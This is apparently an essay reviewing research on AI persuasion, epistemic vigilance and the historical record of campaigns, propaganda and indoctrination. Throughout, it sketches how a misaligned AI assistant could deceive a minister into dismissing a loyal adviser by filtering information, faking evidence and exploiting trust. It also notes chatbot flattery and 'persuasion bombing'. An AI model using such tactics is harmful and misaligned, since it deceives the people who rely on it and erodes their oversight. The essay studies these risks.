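The blogger Dynomight reached a similar conclusion. According to a footnote in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Dynomight came to take AI persuasion more seriously because AI would have so much of people's time and trust. The footnote lists five of Dynomight's corrections: people are very persuadable; the AI, which Dynomight calls "the Being", would be everywhere; it could be completely honest; opting out would be painful; and everyone else would be using it.

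Honest advisers have an advantage over liars because they gain trust each time somebody checks what they say. Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that most persuasion already works by showing people true evidence that something is in their interest. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the person and the AI or its owner. Binder compares it to a market maker, who stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns the small difference between the two prices. The customers benefit too, because they can trade whenever they like. Binder thinks this kind of honest persuasion sets a lower limit on how persuasive an AI could be, and that for a sufficiently intelligent model even that limit is likely to be well above human level.

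An honest AI still could not bring about every possible outcome. If the minister's adviser is loyal and good at his job, there may be no honest case for dismissing him. The AI would have more influence over which worthwhile things the minister gets round to doing. If she has a hundred good proposals and time for ten, an AI that draws up the shortlist could shape her government's record without misleading her about any proposal.

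Competitive pressure gives her a reason to use AI for most of her work, but she doesn't have to take its word on everything. She will rarely dismiss a longtime adviser, and she could spend an afternoon phoning people who have worked with him without falling much behind her rivals. But vigilance takes a lot of effort if any of hundreds of decisions might be the one that the AI cares about. The author stresses that people may have to be on guard all the time against an AI that only has to succeed occasionally.

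### Persuasion or deference?

One commenter on the essay objected that human advisers are biased too. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats their own field studies, and some have political leanings. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, and democracy has survived this. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause problems of about the same size, unless they became superintelligent or events became too strange for leaders to follow even with help from competing advisers. The commenter also thought AI companies would probably control what their systems say about the biggest questions, such as whether AI is dangerous, and asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers would not have anyway.

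The author replied that biased human advisers have done limited damage because each found it hard to influence many decision-makers, and because politicians still did nearly all the thinking about whether the advice was true, what the adviser stood to gain and what opponents thought. An AI would be an executive assistant as well as an adviser, and would take over part of that thinking by summarising documents and conversations. The author had no particular catastrophic belief in mind, but thought that many decisions could be disastrous together even if none was disastrous alone.

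The commenter accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such a capable AI, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. The commenter also found it odd that the argument of an essay about extremely persuasive AI depended so little on how well the AI persuades. The author had already conceded most of this, writing that the AI's persuasive ability might not need to be "that good" if people trusted it and it controlled their information.

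Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion from manipulation much as Jones and Bergen do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses "persuasion" for a loose set of abilities that includes deception and building relationships. Whether the scenario is called manipulation, in Simon's sense, or persuasion, in Linch's, the AI has steered the politician.

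The commenter's distinction matters more for deciding what to measure. If deference is the danger, an AI could do badly in a nine-minute debate with a stranger and still have great power over someone who has relied on it for a year. Limiting how persuasively it writes would not help much. Testing whether its advice is honest and making sure officials can still judge that advice themselves would be more useful.

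### Could trust make a choice a foregone conclusion?

A party steering a choice must be able to get whichever outcome it picks, and trust suits this because much of it doesn't depend on the claim in question. The essay lists eight influences on what people believe. Four of them would favour almost any claim a trusted AI made: the source's past record, the beliefs of other people nearby, the view of authorities, and how often a person hears the claim. The AI could use these to save the adviser as easily as to remove him. Two more, whether a belief is profitable and whether it fits a person's identity, depend more on the claim's content, but the AI can often frame the claim to suit. It can also select or fake the evidence, which is the seventh influence. The author thinks the last, a person's own effort to find the truth, would be the hardest to exploit, but expects most officials not to make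 that effort.

Near certainty is harder to establish. The author calls the scenario plausible but gives no probability, and an AI that needs to succeed only occasionally may fail most of the time. If ten of its hundred attempted deceptions succeed, it may do great harm, even though nobody could have counted on any particular one working. Its chances would be best on decisions people make with little thought, such as which of forty letters a minister should answer personally. Persuading her to dismiss a longtime colleague would be much harder, because she will care about getting it right and will probably talk to him first.

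The outcome must also be the same whatever the facts are, and that depends heavily on what the AI lies about. The politician learned that the AI had been right about the infrastructure bill because the state had to pay for the repairs. A false claim about a bridge could be exposed in the same way, which would damage the trust that the AI relies on. Secret disloyalty is safer to lie about because even real disloyalty would leave little visible evidence, and a disloyal adviser would deny it just as a loyal one would. Once the adviser has gone, nobody can see how he would have behaved.

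Even then, the AI has to keep his side of the story from reaching her. He could show her the original messages himself, even if his own AI joined in the deception, as the author assumes.

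## The case that people evolved to resist being steered

People had to deal with self-interested advisers long before anyone built an AI. Some researchers think this history left them hard to fool, which would make the minister harder to steer than the story of the trusted assistant suggests. Sperber, Clément and colleagues set out the theory behind this view in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). The term refers to the mental mechanisms people use to judge whether a speaker and a message deserve belief. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of the paper's seven authors, developed the idea in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He thinks people are more often too hard to influence than too easy.

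### Why anyone listens at all

The theory starts from a conflict of interest between listeners, who want true and relevant information, and speakers, who want to influence their listeners and do best by saying whatever achieves that, true or false. Sometimes these aims coincide, as when parents teach their children, but often they don't. Sperber and colleagues think dishonesty is a bigger problem for listeners than honest error, because other people are mistaken no more often than we are. If listeners had lost more from lies than they gained from the truth, evolution would have favoured those who ignored what others said. Yet people rely on communication for almost everything, so listeners must be able to adjust their trust well enough to gain more than they lose on average.

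Mercier traces this reasoning to work on animal signals by Richard Dawkins and a colleague in the 1970s and 1980s. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave two examples. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs are near. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs learn that they probably wouldn't catch it, and both sides avoid a chase. A foetus, by contrast, has no honest way to show its mother how much nourishment it needs, and it benefits from asking for too much. Both bodies produce vast amounts of hormones to counteract each other, and no information gets through.

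An example with invented figures shows how much the ability to spot lies can help. Suppose a listener gains 1 unit from believing a true message and loses 9 from believing a lie. If she believes everything, she gains from listening only while fewer than one message in ten is a lie. If she can spot four lies in five without rejecting any true messages, she gains until about 36 per cent of messages are lies. But she still believes one lie in five, so natural selection could have made listening worthwhile in general without protecting anyone from a particular skilled liar.

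Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people have no such filter at first, and believe whatever they hear until they find a reason not to. His team told participants they would be learning Hopi words, then showed them statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. When something distracted participants as they read FALSE, they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005 other researchers ran similar tests with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic belief disappeared.

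Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd. People walk without fear of collision, but they watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly. On this account, the minister is already watching her AI without having decided to be suspicious of it. But the Hopi experiments also suggest how an AI might get past her vigilance, since she will probably let small statements pass if nothing seems to depend on them. The AI could build up a picture of a disloyal adviser from details that are each too dull to question.

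### How people check a claim and its source

The simplest check is to compare a claim with what the listener already believes. People have to recall related knowledge to understand a sentence, so noticing a contradiction takes little extra effort. Suppose Lucy says that Gil is 22, and her listener believes that Gil is a doctor. Medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. If Lucy is a stranger who seems drunk, the listener will ignore her. If she is Gil's sister and the listener had only a vague idea that he was a doctor, the listener will drop that idea. When people are confident of both the source and the belief, they usually have to stop and think about which to give up.

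A speaker who expects doubt can offer an argument. In one of the paper's examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and Barbara answers that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy only has to accept that the visits took place and see what they suggest, rather than take her word that Steve has a girlfriend. Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to judge the arguments others produce. That would explain why people are so quick to find support for their own side. When people disagree but want the right answer, each can argue for their own side and scrutinise the other. If everyone already agrees, nobody looks for objections, and the group's views often become more extreme.

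People also judge the speaker, who must be both competent and well-meaning to deserve belief. Either quality can vary with the subject. Joan may give excellent advice about Japanese prints, but not when she is trying to sell one. People also consider whether a speaker has been right before. Three-year-olds already prefer to learn from people who have been, and by four, children can predict that a dishonest person will tell them something false.

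Some of these judgements are poor. People form an impression of whether a face is trustworthy within a tenth of a second, and looking for longer hardly changes it. They are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training and even when the speaker is three years old. They therefore lose little protection when a chatbot has no face. They are better protected by checking what it says, what it or its owner stands to gain, and how often it has been right.

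An experiment with language models shows how much the first of these can depend on what people already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems and people each tried to talk others into an answer to a question, sometimes the true answer and sometimes a false one.

| Persuader | Listeners' average initial confidence, out of 100 | Success when arguing for the true answer | Success when arguing for a false answer |
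|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first round | 90 | 82% | 60% |
| AI, final round | 47 | 81% | 78% |
| People, both rounds | 88 | 59% | 34% |

The AI did much better with confident listeners when it argued for the true answer, but with unsure listeners it hardly mattered which answer it argued for. The two AI rounds drew on partly different experiments, but when the researchers pooled them, the advantage of arguing for the truth still grew with listeners' confidence. This is roughly what Sperber and colleagues would expect, because someone who knows little about a question has little to check an answer against. Another result fits their view less well: the AI talked even confident people into false answers 60 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for human persuaders, though that rate is still far from making the outcome certain.

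### Mercier's open vigilance

Mercier thinks our distant ancestors began by believing almost nothing others communicated and gradually became able to believe more. His account assumes that they were more like chimpanzees than like us. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to where something is, because they live among others they have little reason to trust. Mercier rejects the idea that vigilance evolved in an arms race, with people starting out gullible and growing warier as deceivers grew more cunning. If that were right, a superhuman AI would be the next deceiver, and far ahead of people's defenses. Mercier calls the vigilance that evolved in humans "open vigilance". The mechanisms are the ones Sperber and colleagues describe, but the new name stresses their main purpose, which is to let people learn from others who know better.

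When the checks fail, someone who started out sceptical goes back to believing very little, whereas a dupe would believe everything. Mercier sees this scepticism in how people treat the media. They often can't tell where a claim comes from or argue with whoever made it, so they ignore most of what contradicts their views. Among friends and colleagues they can ask questions, and he thinks they mostly change their minds when they should. He cites experiments in which most people get trick logic problems wrong and feel sure they are right, but readily switch once somebody explains the correct answer.

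Mercier therefore thinks the main problem with the modern information environment is that people reject too much. Those who refuse vaccines or think an election was stolen have all heard the accurate version and turned it down. But they may still have been misled, because a person who dismisses the health authorities has often believed someone else's claim that the authorities are lying. A party trying to steer people may also want them to reject something. An AI that hopes to get rid of the minister's adviser only has to give the minister reasons to be vigilant about him, which doesn't require making her more trusting in general.

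He also doubts that people hold many of their strangest beliefs in the ordinary sense. An employee with good evidence of a real conspiracy, such as seeing the boss shred documents, will usually keep quiet for fear of losing their job or worse. People who say the CIA carried out the September 11 attacks describe it as evil and all-powerful, yet accuse it in public without any apparent fear. Sperber and colleagues similarly argue that followers of religious and intellectual authorities may accept a mysterious statement without fully understanding it, because sharing it with the group matters more to them than whether it is true.

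If Mercier is right, getting people to profess a belief gives a persuader much less control over what they do. That would be reassuring for decisions like the employee's, where being wrong has serious consequences, but less so for votes, where the voter risks very little and the vote counts the same however weakly they believe in it.

One objection is that these mechanisms evolved for small groups of people who knew one another. Mercier agrees that conditions have changed, but thinks people cope better than one might expect. He compares information with food. Cheap calories are everywhere, yet even most overweight people eat only about 10 per cent more than they should. But a small surplus every day is how people become overweight, and an AI that someone consults every day could likewise have a large effect through errors that each seem minor.

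### Signs of trustworthiness that cost nothing

A more specific objection is that the signs people use to judge a speaker may mislead them about a chatbot. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts that vigilance works well against human persuaders, but suggests that useful chatbots may get past it without deceiving anyone. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently has usually studied it, and a person who listens patiently has given up time. A language model does both with almost no effort, and it writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the fluency and helpfulness are real but aren't evidence of study or of time given up, as they would be in a person.

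People have learned to discount other signals that take little effort to produce, such as a shop's claim to be the best in town. Maynard argues that they can see how little effort the claim took and what the shop wants. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort and responds to the user's own question, and the chatbot has no obvious motive, though the company that runs it may have one. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek that fits this argument. They found that people were more receptive to messages against their own views when told that an AI was the source. People considered AI better informed and less biased than a person, and less intent on persuading them.

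The hypothesis has two other parts. The first is that someone who asks a chatbot whether an argument is sound, or whether to trust a source, has delegated the checking itself. The second is that chatbots, because developers train them partly on human ratings, learn to agree with people and please them without the tell-tale signs of a person who flatters on purpose. Flattery seems a limited tool for steering, however. It could make the minister surer of what she already thinks, but an AI would have to stop agreeing with her to persuade her of the opposite.

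Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, and leaves deliberate manipulation aside. Experimenters could add hedges and hesitations to an AI's answers to see whether people then believe them less. They could also compare a chatbot's credibility with that of equally fluent human writing, or test whether people notice flattery less often when it comes from a machine. Longer studies could follow users for months to see whether they learn when to doubt an AI. If people gave an AI's polish no more weight than a person's, or quickly learned to ignore it, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

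The best reason to expect the problem to shrink is that people learn. Much of their vigilance comes from experience, and Maynard notes that the public grew sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. But people learn from errors they can see, and an adviser that is nearly always right makes very few. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, feel sure they would notice if it misled them, and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Their experience with AI could equally well make them better judges of it.

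The hypothesis should apply least when users have been warned that the AI may mislead them, know the stakes are high, are experts, or compare its answers with other sources. By this measure too, the minister is safer when she decides her adviser's future than when she skims her letters.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested a mild warning in conversations where an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. When the researchers told people openly that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than without the warning. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without using evidence or reasoned counterargument, its effect was about 7 points smaller than usual. People seem to have responded to the evidence. This is how open vigilance should work, since good evidence is no worse for coming from someone who wants to persuade.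 The experiment doesn't show whether a warning would protect people from an AI with bad evidence.

The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks results like these reflect well on people. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, he argues that if persuasion needs evidence, people can only be persuaded of what someone can reasonably claim. This holds as long as listeners can tell sound evidence from invented evidence, and later experiments raise doubts about that. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford adds that talking has always persuaded people better than broadcasting, and that AI makes it possible to talk with everyone. This complicates Mercier's account, since he thinks people ignore the media partly because they can't argue with it, and that reason doesn't apply to chatbots.

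### Do people argue back?

People may not take the opportunity to argue back. Tomaino and Jung found that people argued back less, and were persuaded more, when they believed they were talking to an AI. They measured arguing back by the words participants used. In those conversations, participants disagreed openly less often, used fewer negations and words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

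Tomaino's explanation for the result is that people strengthen their own opinions each time they think of a new reason to defend them. Someone who prefers morning exercise, for example, has to think of another reason for mornings after hearing the case for evenings. People enjoy changing someone's mind, so they make this effort more readily with a human opponent than with a machine whose position seems fixed.

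Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, and also when they gave them the explicit goal of persuading their partner. When participants read a message but could not reply, the AI had no advantage over a human source. The effect therefore seems to depend on how people approach the conversation, which a sentence of instruction can change.

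The finding fits Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning surprisingly well. If people produce arguments mainly to convince others, they will produce fewer when they think nobody is there to convince. But someone who argues less may just be listening better, since the theory also holds that people are biased when they defend their own views and more careful when they assess other people's. The experiments can't show whether people listened better or judged the AI's arguments badly, because the choice between morning and evening exercise has no correct answer. Repeating them with factual questions, and having the AI argue for false answers half the time, would help to show which happened.

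Other studies have found mixed results on whether knowing that a speaker is an AI makes people easier to persuade. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* reported an experiment in which an AI label made little difference, and PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a similar result for conspiracy theories. In spoken debates, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that AI swayed people more noticeably when they did not know it was involved. FBK Magazine describes a debate study in which people who thought they faced an AI agreed more with their opponent. But the participants were guessing, and some may have decided their opponent was an AI because they had come to agree with it.

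Arguing back may also work less well against an AI than against a person. MIT Sloan reports a study in which 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Many questioned GPT-4's suggestions or asked it to justify them, and it often responded with more persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". A chatbot will go on producing plausible reasons for as long as anybody asks, whereas a human adviser who is bluffing may get tired or run out of things to say. The consultants would therefore have learned more by checking GPT-4's claims elsewhere.

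### What the theory predicts about AI

Sperber and colleagues consider several of their own assumptions rather speculative, but their theory makes fairly definite predictions about AI. An AI that people distrust should find it very hard to talk them into anything they think implausible, however well it writes. A hostile government's chatbot could not get the minister to dismiss her adviser by asserting that he was a traitor. It could still convince her of something she could verify, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. If she trusted the AI, she would accept its word on most things she had no firm view about. But if it made a surprising accusation against an old colleague, she would have to stop and weigh her trust in the AI against her trust in him.

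These predictions rule out an AI that can get anyone to believe anything. They are compatible with one that steers many choices, if people trust it and know little about the matter. Trust alone might well be enough to steer the minister if her adviser had joined her office a month ago, but it would not be enough if she had worked closely with him for ten years and had seen how he behaved when their interests differed.

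The vigilance the theory describes also offers little protection against false corroboration. Sperber and colleagues think people notice copying between two witnesses when it is obvious, as it often is face to face, but seldom notice it when a claim has spread through a large group. The minister who hears the same accusation from six sources has the same difficulty telling whether they copied each other. Sperber and colleagues concede that vigilance does not stop "mistaken ideas, undeserved reputations and empty creeds" from taking over whole populations.

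In 2010 they argued that people did not trust Google blindly. People had adopted it because it worked, and could still apply their ordinary checks to the pages it ranked highly. An AI assistant usually reads the pages and reports their contents to the user, which leaves the user less to check. If it has also been right for years, the minister's own vigilance will lead the minister to trust it more, as it should with an honest adviser.

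For this reason, Sperber and colleagues put some of their hope in institutions. Courts question witnesses and hear both sides, and scientists review one another's work, whether or not anyone involved feels suspicious. A government could similarly require a minister to hear an accused adviser in person, and look at the documents he brings, before she dismisses him.

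## What mass persuasion has and has not achieved

Mass persuasion is the attempt to influence large populations through advertising, campaigns, broadcasting or propaganda. If people are as hard to persuade as Mercier thinks, it should mostly fail. According to 80,000 Hours, Mercier argues in his book that it almost never leads to big changes in public opinion. Elections are a good test because campaigns spend heavily to win votes and researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts.

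### What campaigns get for their money

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analyses 49 field experiments, which are randomised tests on people in ordinary life. Forty came from earlier research, and Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine. American campaigns tried to persuade some voters by post, by phone, on the doorstep or through advertisements, and left others alone for comparison. From the earlier experiments, the paper estimates that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate the data allowed was one in 175.

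The nine new studies focused on conversation, which the researchers expected to be the most effective kind of contact. Canvassers from the organisation Working America asked people at their doors which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. The organisation had already signed the same people up for a survey on dozens of political and social questions, so they were unlikely to connect the survey with the visit. A randomly chosen control group heard an unrelated message, and the researchers compared only people who had come to the door. Across the new and older studies combined, phone calls and visits close to a general election raised support for a candidate by an estimated 0.58 percentage points. The margin of error ran from −0.50 to 1.66, so the true effect could easily be zero.

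The canvassers were capable of persuading voters. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, support for their candidate was about 11 points higher among the people they had talked to a week earlier. About 9 points seemed to remain in the last week of the campaign, though that estimate was much less certain. They also gained six points in a special election in Washington State and had some success in Ohio's Senate race in August 2016, but neither effect lasted until the vote.

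Kalla and Broockman attribute this pattern to how much other information voters have. By the end of a general election, people have learned from the news most of what a canvasser could tell them, and nearly everyone decides by party label. Voters can't do that in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, or on a ballot measure, which has no party label. Campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by about 3 points on average. Contact can also work months before a general election, when few people have heard the other side, but the effect fades as they hear more.

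The minister's decision about her adviser is more like a primary than a general election. She has no party label to rely on, and an AI that filters her reading could hide the case for the adviser from her. The finding of no effect is therefore a poor guide to her situation. The 11-point effect in Philadelphia, which came from a single conversation with a stranger, is a better guide, but it is far from near certainty.

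The experiments rule out the possibility that campaigns look weak only because rivals cancel out each other's work. A rival campaign had no way of knowing which voters were in the control group, so it couldn't have countered the canvassers only among the voters they had contacted. A cumulative effect is harder to rule out, because each experiment measured the effect of one more contact on top of whatever else voters had received. Kalla and Broockman accept that many contacts together might achieve something that one does not.

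Campaigns did better when they put great effort into finding voters who could be persuaded. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to learn which kinds of people responded, then sent its canvassers to them. In a briefing for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this method won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for their main finding, and they warn that it could be a fluke. If the effect is real, it supports the argument that persuasion is an optimisation problem, and an AI could run such tests far more cheaply. Even with this method, most conversations won no vote.

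### Do small averages hide large effects?

These small averages could still hide large differences between voters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for such differences in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). During the 2016 presidential campaign they ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans, testing 49 real advertisements soon after their release. Some participants watched one or two campaign advertisements and others watched a car insurance advertisement. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they meant to vote.

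The campaign advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects of 8 to 14 points for AI conversations about policy, where opinions are probably easier to move. The advertisements' effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Inattention doesn't explain these small effects, because more than 90 per cent of those who had watched a campaign advertisement remembered doing so, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects the paper's figures but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

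The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attack ads and positive ones, and in closely fought states and safe ones. A campaign would therefore have gained little by matching its ads to voters' parties or states. This is evidence against the idea that different messages win over very different people, but only for broad groups, since individuals may differ in ways that party membership doesn't capture.

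People might also respond differently to advertisements they come across in ordinary life. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and compared the actual votes in areas that did and did not receive them. The effect was again small. Coppock nonetheless pointed out, in the university press release *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), that effects of this size could decide a close election.

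### The persuasion rate

Comparing an advertisement that everybody saw with a letter that hardly anyone opened is difficult, because the raw change in votes depends on how many people got the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of research on consumers, voters, donors and investors, therefore converted results into persuasion rates wherever they could. The persuasion rate is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already convinced:

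persuasion rate = 100 × (difference in behaviour) ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already convinced)

The formula compares the group that the persuader targeted with a control group. In one example, a campaign sends letters urging people to vote, and turnout rises by only 1 percentage point. But only 10 per cent of the targeted group receive a letter, and 80 per cent would have voted anyway. Of every 1,000 people targeted, 100 get the letter, and 20 of those were not already going to vote. Turnout rises by 10 people, so the letter persuades half of those it could have persuaded. The formula gives the same answer: 100 × 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 per cent.

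Real messages did much worse than this invented one, as a selection of the review's figures shows.

| Message | Behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraisers at the door, for a local university | Giving money | 29.7% |
| Free subscription to the *Washington Post* | Voting Democratic | 20.0% |
| Canvassers at the door, New Haven | Turning out to vote | 15.6% |
| Cards by post, New Haven | Turning out to vote | 1.0% |
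| Independent television channel, Russia | Voting for anti-Putin parties | 7.7% |
| *Denver Post* endorsement of Al Gore, a surprise | Intending to vote for Gore | 6.5% |
| *New York Times* endorsement of Gore, expected | Intending to vote for Gore | 2.0% |

The fundraisers had the highest success rate in the review, yet seven in ten of the households that opened the door gave nothing, so the result was far from a foregone conclusion. The New Haven canvassers only asked people to vote, which most people already think they should do. They might have had far less success if they had asked people to stay at home.

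Personal contact worked much better than mail in New Haven, although the canvassers and the cards gave people the same information. The endorsements suggest that readers considered the source as well as the message, since they learn little when a newspaper backs the candidate they expected it to back. People who knew the subject were also harder to persuade. One additional yogurt commercial a week affected households that had never bought the brand as much as a 10-cent price cut, but had only a fifth of that effect on households that had.

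Advertisers have often struggled to show that their advertising works. In the early 1960s the brewer Anheuser-Busch advertised more in some markets and less in others. Sales rose in both, and the company cut its advertising in most places. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that many such tests were not properly randomised, but the most likely errors would have made advertising look more effective than it was.

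### Partisan television and hate radio

A broadcaster can reach the same people every day for years. Between 1996 and 2000, some American towns gained access to Fox News, a conservative cable channel, and others did not. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) found in *The Fox News effect* that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that got it. They estimated that the channel convinced 3 to 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. A later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gives a baseline estimate of 4 to 8 per cent.

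*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) estimated Fox News's effect on voting by using the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number on their television. Where Fox's number led people to watch 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican vote among them rose by 0.3 points. The paper then modeled how viewers choose channels and how their politics change as they watch. In this model, removing Fox would have reduced the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as its audience grew and its slant became more conservative. The 2004 reduction would have been enough to cost George W. Bush his lead in the popular vote.

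The later figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that years of exposure can have effects that a single advertisement can't. Part of the reason is that people who like conservative news watch more of it and become more conservative, which makes them like it more. The same amount of extra viewing of MSNBC, which adopted a liberal slant during the period, had no measurable effect, though the estimate was imprecise. A channel may therefore be able to push its audience further in the direction the audience already leans, but not in the other direction.

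The political effect of radio in prewar Germany depended on who controlled it and where it was heard. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* that the Nazis' popularity grew more slowly in areas with radio access while the Weimar government broadcast political news in its own favour. Once Hitler was chancellor and the Nazis controlled the broadcasts, radio helped the party to enrol members and incited ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. This propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and it backfired where anti-Semitism had been weak.

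During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a popular radio station urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the violence, to the broadcasts. The station also increased militia violence in villages near those that could receive it, apparently because listeners drew others in. This indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

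These figures are based on which villages could receive the signal, not on who listened. They also don't show how much the station changed people's beliefs. It may have convinced some people that they should kill, and it may have shown others who were already willing that the authorities supported them. A persuader that can add a tenth to a genocide is extremely dangerous, but on the same estimate, about nine-tenths of the violence would have happened without the broadcasts.

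### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Some canvassing has produced lasting changes in attitudes. In deep canvassing, the canvasser asks about a voter's own experiences, listens without judging and shares a story in return. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, tested conversations of about ten minutes with voters in South Florida. Canvassers asked the voters to recall being judged for being different. Prejudice against transgender people fell substantially, and the drop lasted at least three months. Support for an anti-discrimination law also rose, even after the voters had heard arguments against the law.

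Later experiments by the same pair, with 6,869 voters in seven places, found a smaller effect on attitudes to immigrants. The effect was about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question, and lasted at least four months. It came from conversations that included an exchange of stories. Otherwise identical conversations in which canvassers offered only arguments had no effect.

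Deep canvassing shows that a short conversation can have a lasting effect on people's views, even on a subject they feel strongly about. It probably worked where election canvassing had failed partly because few voters had a party's candidate to defend. However, it has mostly been used to make people more tolerant, and nobody knows whether it would work as well to make them less tolerant. Remembering being treated unfairly gives a person a reason to sympathise with others in that position, but little reason to become more hostile.

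### Recruits and prisoners

Religious recruiters have had far more time with people than canvassers have. In the 1970s many parents believed that the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, was brainwashing their children. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops near London in 1979, where members surrounded them with lectures, company and affection. About nine in ten did not join. Most of those who did soon left, and after two years no more than about one in twenty of the original group were still full-time members.

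These people had also agreed to attend, so they were probably more open to the church than the general public. If the workshops had worked by overpowering people's minds, they should have worked on most of those present. Instead, the church appears to have been good at finding the few people its way of life suited, which is also how sceptics explain the success of good salesmen.

Chinese and North Korean forces had even more control over the Americans they captured in the Korean War. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners, described how the Chinese separated men from their leaders, held back letters from home, recruited informers and made prisoners attend long political lectures. Some prisoners lived like this for more than two years. When the war ended, about 4,400 Americans went home and 21 refused to. Most of the 21 later returned to the United States.

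Their captors were much more successful at getting prisoners to cooperate. Many signed peace petitions or recorded broadcasts, and a few dozen airmen falsely confessed to dropping germ weapons, then withdrew their confessions once they were free. The captors used threats, hunger and sometimes torture, so this was force rather than steering. But it shows that someone who controls a person's surroundings can obtain a particular act without changing the person's beliefs, though the control may have to last as long as the cooperation is needed.

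### Was time the bottleneck?

Propaganda has often disappointed governments, but in *Risks from AI persuasion* Barnes gives a reason why AI might do better. She accepts that there are no clear examples of easy ways to influence people on a large scale, but she thinks persuaders have mainly lacked personal interaction time. No campaign can afford to have somebody talk to every voter every day. Friends and partners do have the time, and she expects that they influence people's views much more, although she concedes that data on this are hard to get. An AI companion or assistant could spend that much time with millions of people at once.

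Barnes's argument is a good answer to the evidence on advertisements, letters and endorsements. A television commercial can't find out what a viewer cares about or respond to an objection, so its failure is weak evidence about a persuader that can do both. The argument also fits the evidence on cable news, which viewers choose to watch for many hours.

The argument is less convincing about canvassing. Working America's canvassers had personal conversations with voters about the issue each voter had named, yet close to a general election they changed almost no votes. Barnes could answer that a few minutes is too short, but later deep-canvassing experiments suggest that time was not the only thing missing. In those experiments, conversations that included stories had an effect, while otherwise identical ones with arguments alone had none.

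The workshops and the prison camps are the hardest cases for her argument. Recruiters had days or weeks of a person's attention, and captors had months or years, yet most people did not come to believe what they were told. Extensive personal contact is evidently not enough to make someone's beliefs a foregone conclusion. An AI could add skill that the recruiters lacked, such as lessons from millions of earlier conversations, but that is a different argument from the one about time.

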